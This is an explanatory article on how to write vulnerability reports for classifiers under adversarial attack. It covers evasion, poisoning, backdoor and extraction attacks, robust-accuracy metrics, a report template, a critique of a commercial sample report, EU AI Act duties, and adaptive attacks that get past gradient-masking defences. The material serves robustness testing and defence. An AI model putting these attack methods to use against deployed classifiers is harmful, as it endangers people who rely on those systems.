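# Explainable vulnerability reports for classifiers: showing which parts fail under attack

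## What a classifier vulnerability report is and who needs one

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts e-mails into spam and not spam, and a driver-assistance system sorts photographs of road signs into stop signs, speed limits and so on. Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers give a training program many inputs labeled with the correct class, and the program adjusts the model to match those labels as closely as possible. The developers then run the model on a separate test set. Its accuracy is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly.

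A classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs does not predict how it will perform when someone deliberately alters an input to cause a wrong answer. A vulnerability report describes how and where a given classifier fails under such attacks, and what those failures mean for its use. Most of its readers did not build the classifier and cannot test it themselves. An explainable report gives the overall failure rate and also identifies which classes, inputs, features or internal components fail.

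### How a small change produces an error

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. An image classifier uses them all to calculate one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. Anyone who knows the model's inner workings can calculate whether raising or lowering each number moves the scores towards a wrong class. Changing one number slightly has almost no effect, but changing all 3,072 slightly, each in its harmful direction, can make the classifier return the wrong class for a picture that a person still sees as, for example, a stop sign. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

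The earliest known cases of changing an input to make a classifier err date to 1988, and the first against spam filters to 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks, the kind of model behind most image classifiers. Researchers have also made a classifier misread real road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

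A network trained without any defence can have no resistance to attack. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined one whose accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 94.78% to 0% under attack. They attribute this to the size of the region of images that the network confidently assigns to each class. Real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 independent ways, by their estimates, but the images in the network's region vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible ways. A region that large passes close to almost any picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture into it. Across 18 networks, they found that the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, as their explanation predicts.

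Geometry may not be the whole cause. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 classifiers on the same pictures at four resolutions and found that attacks need smaller changes as resolution rises. They could not tell whether the cause was high-dimensional space itself or the design of neural networks. Defences help, but only partly. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classifies 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.28% under attack.

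### Attacks on inputs, on training data and on the model

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on classifiers by when they happen and what the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model, for example by putting stickers on road signs.

In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. In one variety, the backdoor, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular pattern appears in the input. The attacker must plant the pattern in the training data and later show it to the finished model.

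Privacy attacks extract information from a model without changing its answers. An attacker who queries a model and studies its replies may work out details of its parameters or design (model extraction, a step towards copying it), reconstruct some of its training data, or find out whether a given person's record was in that data. Vassilev and colleagues also list attacks that slow a system down or make it unavailable.

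Attacks on inputs are the main subject here, and "attack" alone means a change to the input. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Testers often assume the white-box case because it is the worst. Limiting attackers to black-box access protects a model less than one might expect, since recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find a successful change.

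### Budget, robust accuracy and attack success rate

An attacker who can change an input without limit can defeat any classifier, for example by replacing the stop sign with a picture of a cat. A test therefore needs a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, and must state how that change is measured. The budget is meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. A common budget for small images is 8/255 per pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of image classifiers, uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and half of it, 4/255, for the larger photographs in ImageNet.

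Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the attack. In the strict definition, an input counts only if the answer is correct for every change δ within the budget ε:

f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the input, y its correct class, f(x) the classifier's answer, and ‖δ‖∞ the largest change to any single number in the input. Computing the exact figure is intractable for realistic models, so testers run strong attacks and count the inputs on which every attack fails. A better attack might succeed on some of those inputs, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

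The attack success rate has a different base, the inputs classified correctly before the attack. It is the share of those inputs that the attack turns into errors. In an invented example, testers attack a road-sign classifier with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. The classifier has four classes, including stop signs, and the test set has 800 images, 200 per class.

| Invented road-sign classifier | Images | Share of all 800 |
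|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 768 | 96% |
| Wrong without attack | 32 | 4% |
| Correct under attack | 496 | 62% |
| Turned from correct to wrong by the attack | 272 | 34% |

Robust accuracy is 496 out of 800, or 62%. It is tempting to subtract this from 100 and conclude that the attack succeeds 38% of the time. But that 38% is 304 images, and 32 of them were wrong before anyone attacked. The attack had 768 correct answers to spoil and spoiled 272, which is 35%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the general relation:

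robust accuracy = accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For the invented classifier, this is 0.96 × (1 − 272/768) = 0.62. Simple subtraction works only for a model with 100% accuracy (*RobustBlack*, 2024).

The gap of three percentage points grows quickly as the classifier's accuracy without an attack falls. A classifier with 70% accuracy and the same 62% under attack would have an attack success rate of only 11%, and would look far more robust only because it made more mistakes before the attack. Published work also differs on the denominator. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of inputs first classified correctly, whereas *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by the number of all inputs. When an attack success rate is given without its denominator, the reader has to find out which one was used. The 62%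 is also an average over four classes, so it can hide a class with much lower accuracy.

A pixel budget also covers only some of what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

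### Readers and their decisions

The buyer, say a carmaker comparing two traffic-sign classifiers, must decide which to take, if either, and how much accuracy without attack to give up for robustness. This loss of accuracy is easy to miss. Bunzel complains that papers on hardened models rarely mention how well an ordinary model does on the same task. Across 98 hardened CIFAR-10 models, the mean accuracy without attack was 87.49%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from comparing weaker designs with stronger ones, but the hardened models still averaged 7.59 percentage points below ordinary models of the same or a related design.

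The deployer decides where to use the classifier and with what safeguards, such as whether a car may act on the classifier's reading of a road sign alone or must check it against a map. A regulator decides whether to permit the use and what to require first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a standard document to accompany every trained model, partly to help policy makers work out what to ask.

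Another reader is the affected person, such as the pedestrian at the crossing or the applicant whose e-mail lands in the spam folder. This reader has to decide whether to rely on the system, avoid it or contest what it did, and gets the least attention. NIST wrote its taxonomy primarily for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a similar concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a system affects. However, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, makes communication with end-users and "affected entities" one of its thirteen principles. ETSI issued the requirements as a European standard in December 2025.

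The developer, who decides what to repair first, also needs explanations. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners at small European companies, most of whom had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. They often confused attacks on models with other security problems, even moving from evasion to cryptographic keys within a sentence. They also thought about whole workflows, while researchers tend to study a model in isolation. The practitioners' approach seems better here, since a car's sign classifier gets its images from a camera and its output can affect the brakes.

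### What counts as a part

For a developer with a repair to plan, or a deployer with a safeguard to choose, 62% is not much to go on. They need to know which part fails, and "part" can mean four things:

- a class or group of inputs, such as stop signs, or all photographs taken at night;
- an input feature or region, such as one column of a table or the lower left corner of an image;
- a concept that people recognise, such as an octagonal shape or a red border, wherever in the picture it appears;
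- an internal component of the model, such as a layer of a neural network or a single unit within it.

The usual tool for features and regions is an attribution, a score for how much each one contributed to the classifier's answer. One simple way to measure this is to cover a region and see how the classifier's output changes. Suppose the score for "stop" is 0.90 on a photograph of a stop sign and drops to 0.50 when a tester covers the lettering with a grey patch. The lettering then receives an attribution of 0.40. Repeating this over the whole picture gives a map of the regions on which the answer depended. Such maps are easy to overinterpret, because a grey patch is unusual on a road sign and may itself cause some of the drop. This is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually drives the model's answer. Even a high attribution shows only that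 the classifier relied on the lettering, and it takes an attack to show whether somebody could exploit that.

### Where the idea comes from

Vulnerability reports of this kind draw on two older practices, model cards and robustness benchmarks. A model card has nine sections, covering topics such as intended use, metrics, data and ethical considerations, but none is dedicated to attacks. One robustness benchmark, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 16 defended models against 15 attack methods. A year later, Croce and colleagues set up a public leaderboard with one standard set of attacks, because it was often unclear from more than 3,000 papers which defences worked and which only stopped the attacks their inventors had tried. However, a leaderboard ranks whole models and gives each a single robust accuracy.

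*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive visual tool that shows where a binary classifier is vulnerable to poisoned training data. For each training example, the tool calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker would have to insert to change the model's prediction for it. It marks the example as high risk if those poisoned examples would make up less than 5% of the training data, and as low risk if they would make up more than 20%. Other views show how an attack affects the model's overall performance, individual examples, features and the neighbourhood of the target.

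In the first case, the model distinguished handwritten sixes from eights. Under one of the two attack methods, a poisoning rate of 3.5% was enough to flip even the hardest example. The model's overall performance hardly changed, so an owner monitoring accuracy would not have noticed the attack. The second case was a spam filter trained on 400 e-mails. An attack that inserted 51 e-mails raised the number of missed spam messages from 16 to 30. The tool also found another target for which 29 insertions did nearly as much harm, and its feature view identified words an attacker could exploit, such as "will" and "email".

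Four specialists in adversarial machine learning, one of them a co-author, tried the tool and liked it. They were the kind of people Ma and colleagues built it for, namely data scientists and security experts. Even so, the researchers had to keep explaining the displays for much of the first hour of a roughly 90-minute session.

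## What the report must contain

The specialists who tried Ma and colleagues' tool could ask the researchers what a display meant. A buyer or a regulator usually has only the report, so its author has to anticipate their questions. Eight questions cover most of what they will ask. What did the testers test? What attacker did they assume? How hard did they attack? What failed, and where? What would a failure do in use? What did the testers leave out? What can readers do about the failures? Who ran the test, and how can someone else repeat it?

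### What each answer needs

The report must give the exact version of the model tested, because developers retrain classifiers and a new version can fail in new places. It must also describe the surrounding system. In a car, software cuts a road sign out of the camera picture and resizes it before the classifier receives it, and another program may compare the classifier's answer with a map. Testers who feed altered pictures straight into the classifier skip both steps. The cropping might have spoiled the alteration and the map might have caught the error, so readers need to know which steps the test included.

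The threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defences, lists what an attacker may know, including the model's architecture and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training algorithm and data, and any randomness in the model's answers. If the weights are secret, the tester must also state whether the attacker can send queries and what kind of output comes back. According to the paper, a compelling threat model lets the attacker at least know the architecture and training algorithm, and send queries. If a developer's robustness figure depends on a secret architecture, a buyer should ask whether the figure would still hold if a departing engineer disclosed it.

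Testers show how hard they attacked by stating the perturbation budget, how they measured it and the scale of the numbers in the input. They also name the attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting every attack with its settings, especially the number of iterations, or how many times the attack revises its change to the input. An attack that stops early can make a weak classifier look strong. The paper also advises against a massive table of similar attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence.

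HEART Library's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a set of testing tools, recommends that testers show performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. Testing at a single budget can't show whether accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows or holds until a sudden drop, and the two patterns need different safeguards. Computing time is a poor measure of effort. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* counts two models as equally robust if an attack succeeds equally often on both, even if it takes ten seconds per image on one and one second on the other.

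Overall robust accuracy measures how often the classifier is still correct under attack. To show where it fails, testers break the failures down by class and, if they have examined these too, by input region, concept or internal component. The consequences of a failure depend on facts outside the classifier, such as whether a car brakes based on the classifier's output alone. If testers rate severity, they should name the scale they used.

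The report must have a separate entry for what the testers did not test, because readers easily assume that anything unmentioned has no problems. It must also name the testers' employer and whoever paid them. A form for telling a developer about a single flaw is a separate document with different recipients.

### A one-page template

The template below has one row per question. The last column holds entries for the invented road-sign classifier, with new figures for its worst class.

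| Question | What to enter | Invented road-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers test? | Model version and checksum; test data; which parts of the surrounding system the test included | Version 1.0 of the classifier alone, without camera, cropping software or map; 800 photographs, 200 in each of four classes |
| Against what attacker? | The attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and what the attacker can change | Wants any wrong answer; knows the whole model; alters the digital picture |
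| How strongly? | Budget, its measure and the input scale; attacks and settings; results at several budgets | At most 8/255 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1; attacks, settings and other budgets in an annex |
| What failed, and where? | Accuracy with and without attack, as counts; attack success rate with its denominator; worst class; regions, concepts or components, if examined | Without attack 768 of 800 correct (96%), under attack 496 (62%); attack success rate 272 of 768 (35%). Worst class: stop signs, 80 of 200 correct under attack (40%) |
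| What follows in use? | What the system does with a wrong answer; who could carry out the attack; severity, with its scale | A car that acts on the answer alone could pass a stop sign. The tested attacker needs access to the picture inside the car |
| What did the testers leave out? | Attacks, conditions and parts of the system | Stickers or paint on real signs; poisoned training data; the effect of the camera and the cropping |
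| What can readers do? | An action for each reader, with any evidence that it works | Deployer: check each answer against a map. Developer: retrain with attacked stop signs and repeat the whole test. Nobody has tested either remedy yet |
| Who tested, and how can others repeat it? | Tester, payer, date and signature; code, data and random seeds, and who may have them | An outside laboratory, paid by the developer; signed and dated; code and list of images available to the buyer and the regulator |

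The report should show accuracy on the worst class separately. Under attack, the classifier gets 40% of stop signs right, compared with 69% for the other three classes together (416 of 600). The report should also give counts beside the percentages, because 40% of 200 photographs is much firmer evidence than 40% of ten.

The report lists its remedies as untested. Even for a plausible remedy, such as a map check, its value needs to be measured, because maps go out of date and roadworks bring temporary signs.

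### Two published proposals

In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) reviewed the literature on documentation and security in machine learning and found that model cards address security only under ethical considerations, among risks and harms. Appel proposes adding a tenth section to them with five parts: risk analysis, training and evaluation data, model security, measures against stealing and inference attacks, and security testing.

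*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends ten items for studies of attacks on language models. These models write text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, and they often work with retrieved documents and software tools, so some of the items need to be adapted for classifiers. The table compares both proposals with the template.

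| Question | Appel | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | For a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the testers test? | Data sources | System boundary; model and version; context construction | Replace prompts and documents with camera, cropping and pixel scale |
| Against what attacker? | Number of people with access, their level of access, incentives | Attacker capability | Carries over; add what the attacker can change |
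| How strongly? | No entry | No entry | Add budget, attacks and settings |
| What failed, and where? | Results of security tests | Success criterion; utility metric | Carries over; add a breakdown by class |
| What follows in use? | Sensitivity of data, breadth of deployment | Protected asset | Carries over; the asset is usually a correct answer |
| What did the testers leave out? | No entry | No entry | Add |
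| What can readers do? | Defences in place, limits on queries | Defence placement | Carries over |
| Who tested, and how can others repeat it? | Optional link to a testing toolkit | Reproducibility; ethical controls | Carries over; add who tested and who paid |

Appel's section is mostly about circumstances and defences. Test results appear in only one of the five parts, and that part requires no threat model or budget, although Appel discusses threat models earlier in the paper. A developer could complete the section truthfully without telling a buyer how often attacks succeed. The entry on query limits is still worth copying. Black-box attacks need so few queries that a buyer will want to know how many one user can send in an afternoon.

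A longer form also doesn't help if developers leave it blank. Appel cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had an entry for risks and limitations. Appel adds that the people who fill in the new section may lack the information, which could lead to false entries, and that a public card could help attackers. It is still unclear whether the section improves security. Appel suggests testing this by attacking systems with and without the new documentation and comparing the success rates, but has not run the experiment.

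Appel concludes that combining a separate security document with a short security section in the general documentation works best for traditional software, and recommends the same for machine learning. A vulnerability report could be the separate document, and the model card could include a summary of it.

Nine of Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's ten items carry over to classifiers with new examples. The success criterion is simpler because the attacker wants either any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. The utility metric becomes accuracy without attack. As in their list, it exposes defences that "simply break the system". Version and date matter for any classifier that customers reach over the internet, since its owner can replace the model without telling them.

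The tenth item, context construction, covers system prompts, retrieved documents and memory, none of which an image classifier has. The nearest counterpart is the preparation of the image. The list doesn't include a perturbation budget, perhaps because text has no obvious equivalent of a limit such as 8/255 per pixel. Outside the list, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ask authors to report whether an attack needs many queries or access to the model's internals. They also warn against reading too much into an attack success rate, since a language model that writes something unsafe has done less harm than one that sends an unauthorised e-mail. Similarly, a classifier that misreads a stop sign as "give way" and one that misreads it as "speed limit" each count as one success, although the second error is more dangerous.

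### A commercial sample: AIShield, March 2024

AIShield, a Bosch service that tests AI models for security, publishes a ten-page sample of the report its customers receive. The sample, *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), covers evasion attacks on an image classifier with 99% accuracy on 6,000 samples. The first-page summary gives an "adversarial efficacy (max)" of 72%, an alert level of "Critical" and a warning of financial, legal and reputational damage.

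The 72% comes from the largest of the six budgets AIShield lists on the next page. The last column below gives each budget on the 0–255 scale, assuming that pixels in the test ran from 0 to 1.

| Budget (epsilon) | Attack efficacy | Largest change on a 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 12.75 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 25.5 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 51 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 76.5 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 102 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 127.5 |

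On that assumption, the headline budget makes no sense. No value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5:

|v − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 for every v from 0 to 1

An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can therefore set every pixel to 0.5 and turn any picture into the same mid-grey rectangle. No person could tell what the picture had shown, which breaks the rule that the correct label must survive the change. The classifier would give every picture the same answer, and with ten equally common classes it would be wrong on 90% of them. So 72% is a poor measure of the classifier's weakness. It is lower than the 90% that grey rectangles would achieve, which suggests that the attacks missed many changes that would have worked.

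All this depends on the pixel scale, which AIShield does not state. If pixels ran from 0 to 255, a budget of 0.5 would be half of one step in brightness, too little for anyone to notice, and 72% would be alarming. Customers state whether they trained the model on normalised data, meaning pixel values rescaled to a standard range, when they upload it (AIShield, *Image Classification*), but the sample report does not include their answer. AIShield refers readers to the appendix for details of the metrics, but the appendix defines neither epsilon nor efficacy.

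The example files in those instructions are handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. If the sample report also used digits, a budget of 0.3 would be less extreme than it sounds, because a person could still read a digit after its black background rose to 0.3 and its white strokes fell to 0.7. The 44% at that budget would then be a more useful headline figure than the 72%.

Another of AIShield's tables mixes ordinary and attacked samples in different proportions. Accuracy is 99.18% with no attacked samples and 0.52% with only attacked samples. If the attack turned 72% of correct answers into errors, accuracy under attack should be about 0.99 × 0.28, or 28%. AIShield does not explain the difference. The testers may have kept only alterations that had already worked, which would push accuracy towards zero whatever the success rate. Or they may have built a copy of the model and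 found alterations that almost always fooled it, but only 72% of these worked on the original. But the headings of both tables contain the words "on Extracted Model", which normally means such a copy. If so, neither table measures the customer's own classifier.

The four mixtures in between add no information, because each result is within 0.2 percentage points of a weighted average of the two extremes. With 20% attacked samples, for example, the average is 79.45%, and AIShield reports 79.47%.

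Under the heading "Explainability Report", AIShield prints heat maps from two attribution methods, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP. The accompanying text explains the general purpose of explainability but does not connect the maps to a class, an attack or the 72%, so a reader cannot tell whether they show a weakness or ordinary behaviour. The maps would be more useful if AIShield had chosen a class that often failed, shown its maps before and after the attack, and then confined an attack to the highlighted region.

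In the appendix, AIShield lists nearly 40 attack methods but doesn't say which method produced which figure, or with what settings. One of them, DPatch, attacks object detectors, which locate things in a picture, so the list may cover all the attacks the product supports, not just those used in this test.

The choice of remedy also deserves some suspicion. The summary recommends training on AIShield's attack samples or using its defence product. AIShield's *Defense Analysis* (2024), a companion document with the same date, reports that a defence model detects attacks with 99% accuracy. The company that rates the problem as critical also sells the solution. This is common in security testing and does not make the findings wrong, but it is a good reason for the report to state the tester's interests.

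The sample's main strength is its use of rising budgets, which let readers see that the headline describes an extreme case. AIShield uses the same six budgets in another sample report, where efficacy climbs from 8% to 82%. The report on the image classifier also shows original pictures beside their attacked versions, so readers can judge whether the label still fits. It gives accuracy without attack, the number of samples and a confusion matrix. The matrix is a table of actual against predicted classes and could show which classes fail, but AIShield does not say whether it covers attacked pictures. The report also carries a checksum, a string of characters that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. A second checksum, for the model, would let a buyer confirm that the tested version is the one on sale.

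### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document some of this. The relevant wording is on the European Commission's web pages for *Article 13*, *Article 15* and *Annex IV*.

Under Article 13, the instructions for use given to deployers must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system and which deployers can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level, and foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. When appropriate, they must cover performance for the specific groups of people on whom deployers will use the system. This last requirement is the closest the article comes to a breakdown of failures, but it only covers groups of people, so it would not show that a classifier does worse on stop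 signs than on speed limit signs.

Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in those instructions. It treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and puts adversarial examples and data poisoning under cybersecurity. A provider could therefore report good "robustness" based only on tests with blurred or noisy images. Readers looking for attack results should check the cybersecurity entry first.

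Annex IV lists the technical documentation, which is for authorities and for the bodies that certify products. It includes:

- the system's version and intended purpose, and how it interacts with other hardware and software;
- the testing procedures, the test data and the metrics for accuracy and robustness, with an account of why the metrics suit the system;
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed;
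- cybersecurity measures, limitations in performance and foreseeable unintended outcomes.

These requirements match several rows of the template, especially those on what the testers tested and who they were. But the two articles and the annex don't mention a threat model, a perturbation budget or results for the worst class. Technical standards could fill the gap, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the EU had by then published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns Article 15 into concrete checks, including whether the provider carries out adversarial testing, but a provider could pass that check with a test as unclear as AIShield's sample.

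The delay in standards is also one reason why lawmakers postponed the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, leaves the wording of Articles 13 and 15 and Annex IV as it was but changes when they apply:

- from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
- from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I.

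A system already on the market before the date the rules apply to it must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

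The invented road-sign classifier would probably be exempt from these duties. Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the laws on approving motor vehicles as points 18 and 19. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B, and Articles 13 and 15 are not among them. Unless vehicle law adds similar requirements, a carmaker that wants a vulnerability report from its supplier will have to write one into the contract.

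## Running attacks whose results can be trusted

A carmaker can write every row of the template into a contract and still get a worthless report, because the robustness figure depends on how well the testers attacked. Suppose the testers try one weak attack on the invented road-sign classifier, which still gets 90% of the pictures right. They can truthfully report 90%, and the buyer cannot tell from that figure that a better attack with the same budget would have lowered it to 62%.

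Testing with random noise can't replace running an attack, because attackers don't choose their changes at random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### From a threat model to an accuracy curve

Testers start with the threat model, because it determines which attacks are fair. The attacker in the invented example knows the whole model and wants any wrong answer, so the testers should use white-box attacks. Most of these follow the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the classifier's error changes as each number in the picture rises. A single-step attack calculates the gradient once and changes every number by the full budget in the direction that increases the error. An iterative attack takes many smaller steps and recalculates the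 gradient after each one. Testers should also run some black-box attacks, partly to check the white-box ones.

They run all these attacks on every picture and keep the worst result for each:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ 1[f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

n is the number of test pictures, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its correct class and f is the classifier. Each attack a returns a version of the picture within the budget, and one of the attacks returns it unchanged. The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the minimum is 0 if any attack succeeds.

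Accuracy under several attacks has to be calculated by taking the worst result for each picture, then averaging over the pictures. Suppose that, at 8/255, a classifier still gets 528 of the 800 road signs right under one attack and 544 under another. Reporting the stronger attack alone would give 66%. But the two attacks succeed on partly different pictures, and only 496 are classified correctly under both, or 62%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) takes the worst result for each picture across the unaltered version and four attacks.

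In an example from the RobustBench instructions, Croce and colleagues tested a hardened model on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, and it classified 46 correctly. A first attack made it misclassify 19 of those 46. A second attack, tried on the remaining 27, succeeded on one more, leaving 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%. The same model scores 59.53% on the full benchmark, even though the full set of attacks is stronger, so those 50 pictures must have been harder than average.

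Testers then repeat the whole procedure at larger budgets.

| Budget per colour value | Correct, of 800 | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 768 | 96% | – |
| 2/255 | 704 | 88% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 624 | 78% | 19% |
| 8/255 | 496 | 62% | 35% |

On a plot of accuracy against budget, the invented classifier loses four or five points for each extra 1/255, with no sudden drop. The testers should keep increasing the budget well past 8/255, until accuracy reaches zero. No real attacker needs such large changes, but the far end of the curve can show that an attack isn't working.

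### Gradient masking

Attacks sometimes fail on a model that is easy to fool. Suppose the road-sign classifier rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before using it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded picture unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attack no direction to follow. Yet a change of 8 is enough to move almost any value to a different multiple, so pictures that fool the classifier may still exist within the budget. Making the gradient useless to attacks without removing the model's errors is called gradient masking.

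Developers often make a model's gradients misleading by accident. For example, training a model against single-step attacks can leave it with gradients that point in unhelpful directions around each picture. Other models have misleading gradients because of their design, such as spiking neural networks, whose units either fire or don't. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* reports that the resulting jumps make gradients vanish and gradient-based tests unreliable.

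In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and eight colleagues collected the checks that expose such failures in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Three of them need only figures that a good report already contains:

- **A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can do anything a single step can, so it should succeed at least as often.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. Testers should compare the two picture by picture, because averages can hide the cases where only the black-box attack works.
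- **Accuracy stays high at huge budgets.** At half the colour range, where an attacker can turn every picture grey, the invented classifier, with its four equally common classes, could get at most 25% right.

*yet another broken defense* (Carlini, 2024) discusses a published paper that failed the last check. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.5, where a classifier could reach at most about 10%.

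Testers can also double the number of iterations. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had stopped too early. Or they can compute altered pictures on a similar, undefended model and try them on the defended one, which bypasses the hidden gradients. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on the list.

A tester who suspects masking needs an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific model and defence. For the classifier that rounds its inputs, the attack could calculate gradients as if the rounding were absent, then try the altered pictures on the real classifier. If a defence adds random noise, the attack has to work across many draws of the noise. Well-known attacks with default settings are not enough, since their inventors tuned them against older defences. The report should explain why standard attacks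 might fail on this model and what the testers did about it.

A warning sign may also come from a mistake in the test. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found clear signs of masking in the published evaluation of Sabre, a defence its developers described as three times more robust than the previous best. The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. The developers then changed the defence, and Carlini found a second bug. Correcting one more line made accuracy under attack lower than it was without the defence.

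### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two testers may design them differently. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are iterative gradient attacks that adjust their own step size. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

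The four attacks can give very different results on one model, so running only one of them can make a vulnerable model look robust. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for each attack on a face classifier with 95.0% accuracy, at a budget of about 8/255. The classifier still got 88.8% of pictures right under Square Attack, but only 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each gradient attack. It got no picture right under all four attacks.

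RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its leaderboard and restricts which defences may enter. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same answer every time for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. A buyer whose classifier rounds its inputs or adds random noise should therefore not accept an AutoAttack figure alone.

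The current ranking differs from Bunzel's list, where a model with MeanSparse comes first at 75.28%. MeanSparse modifies a network after training. *MeanSparse* (2024) claims new records on three benchmarks, but all three modified models rank below the originals in RobustBench's tables.

| Benchmark | Original model | With MeanSparse, developers' figure | With MeanSparse, RobustBench tables |
|---|---|---|---|
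| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The likely reason is that a later attack did better than AutoAttack. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks and aims to list the best known robust accuracy for each model, while Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack alone. If so, the apparent gain of about 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 was a loss of 0.6 points.

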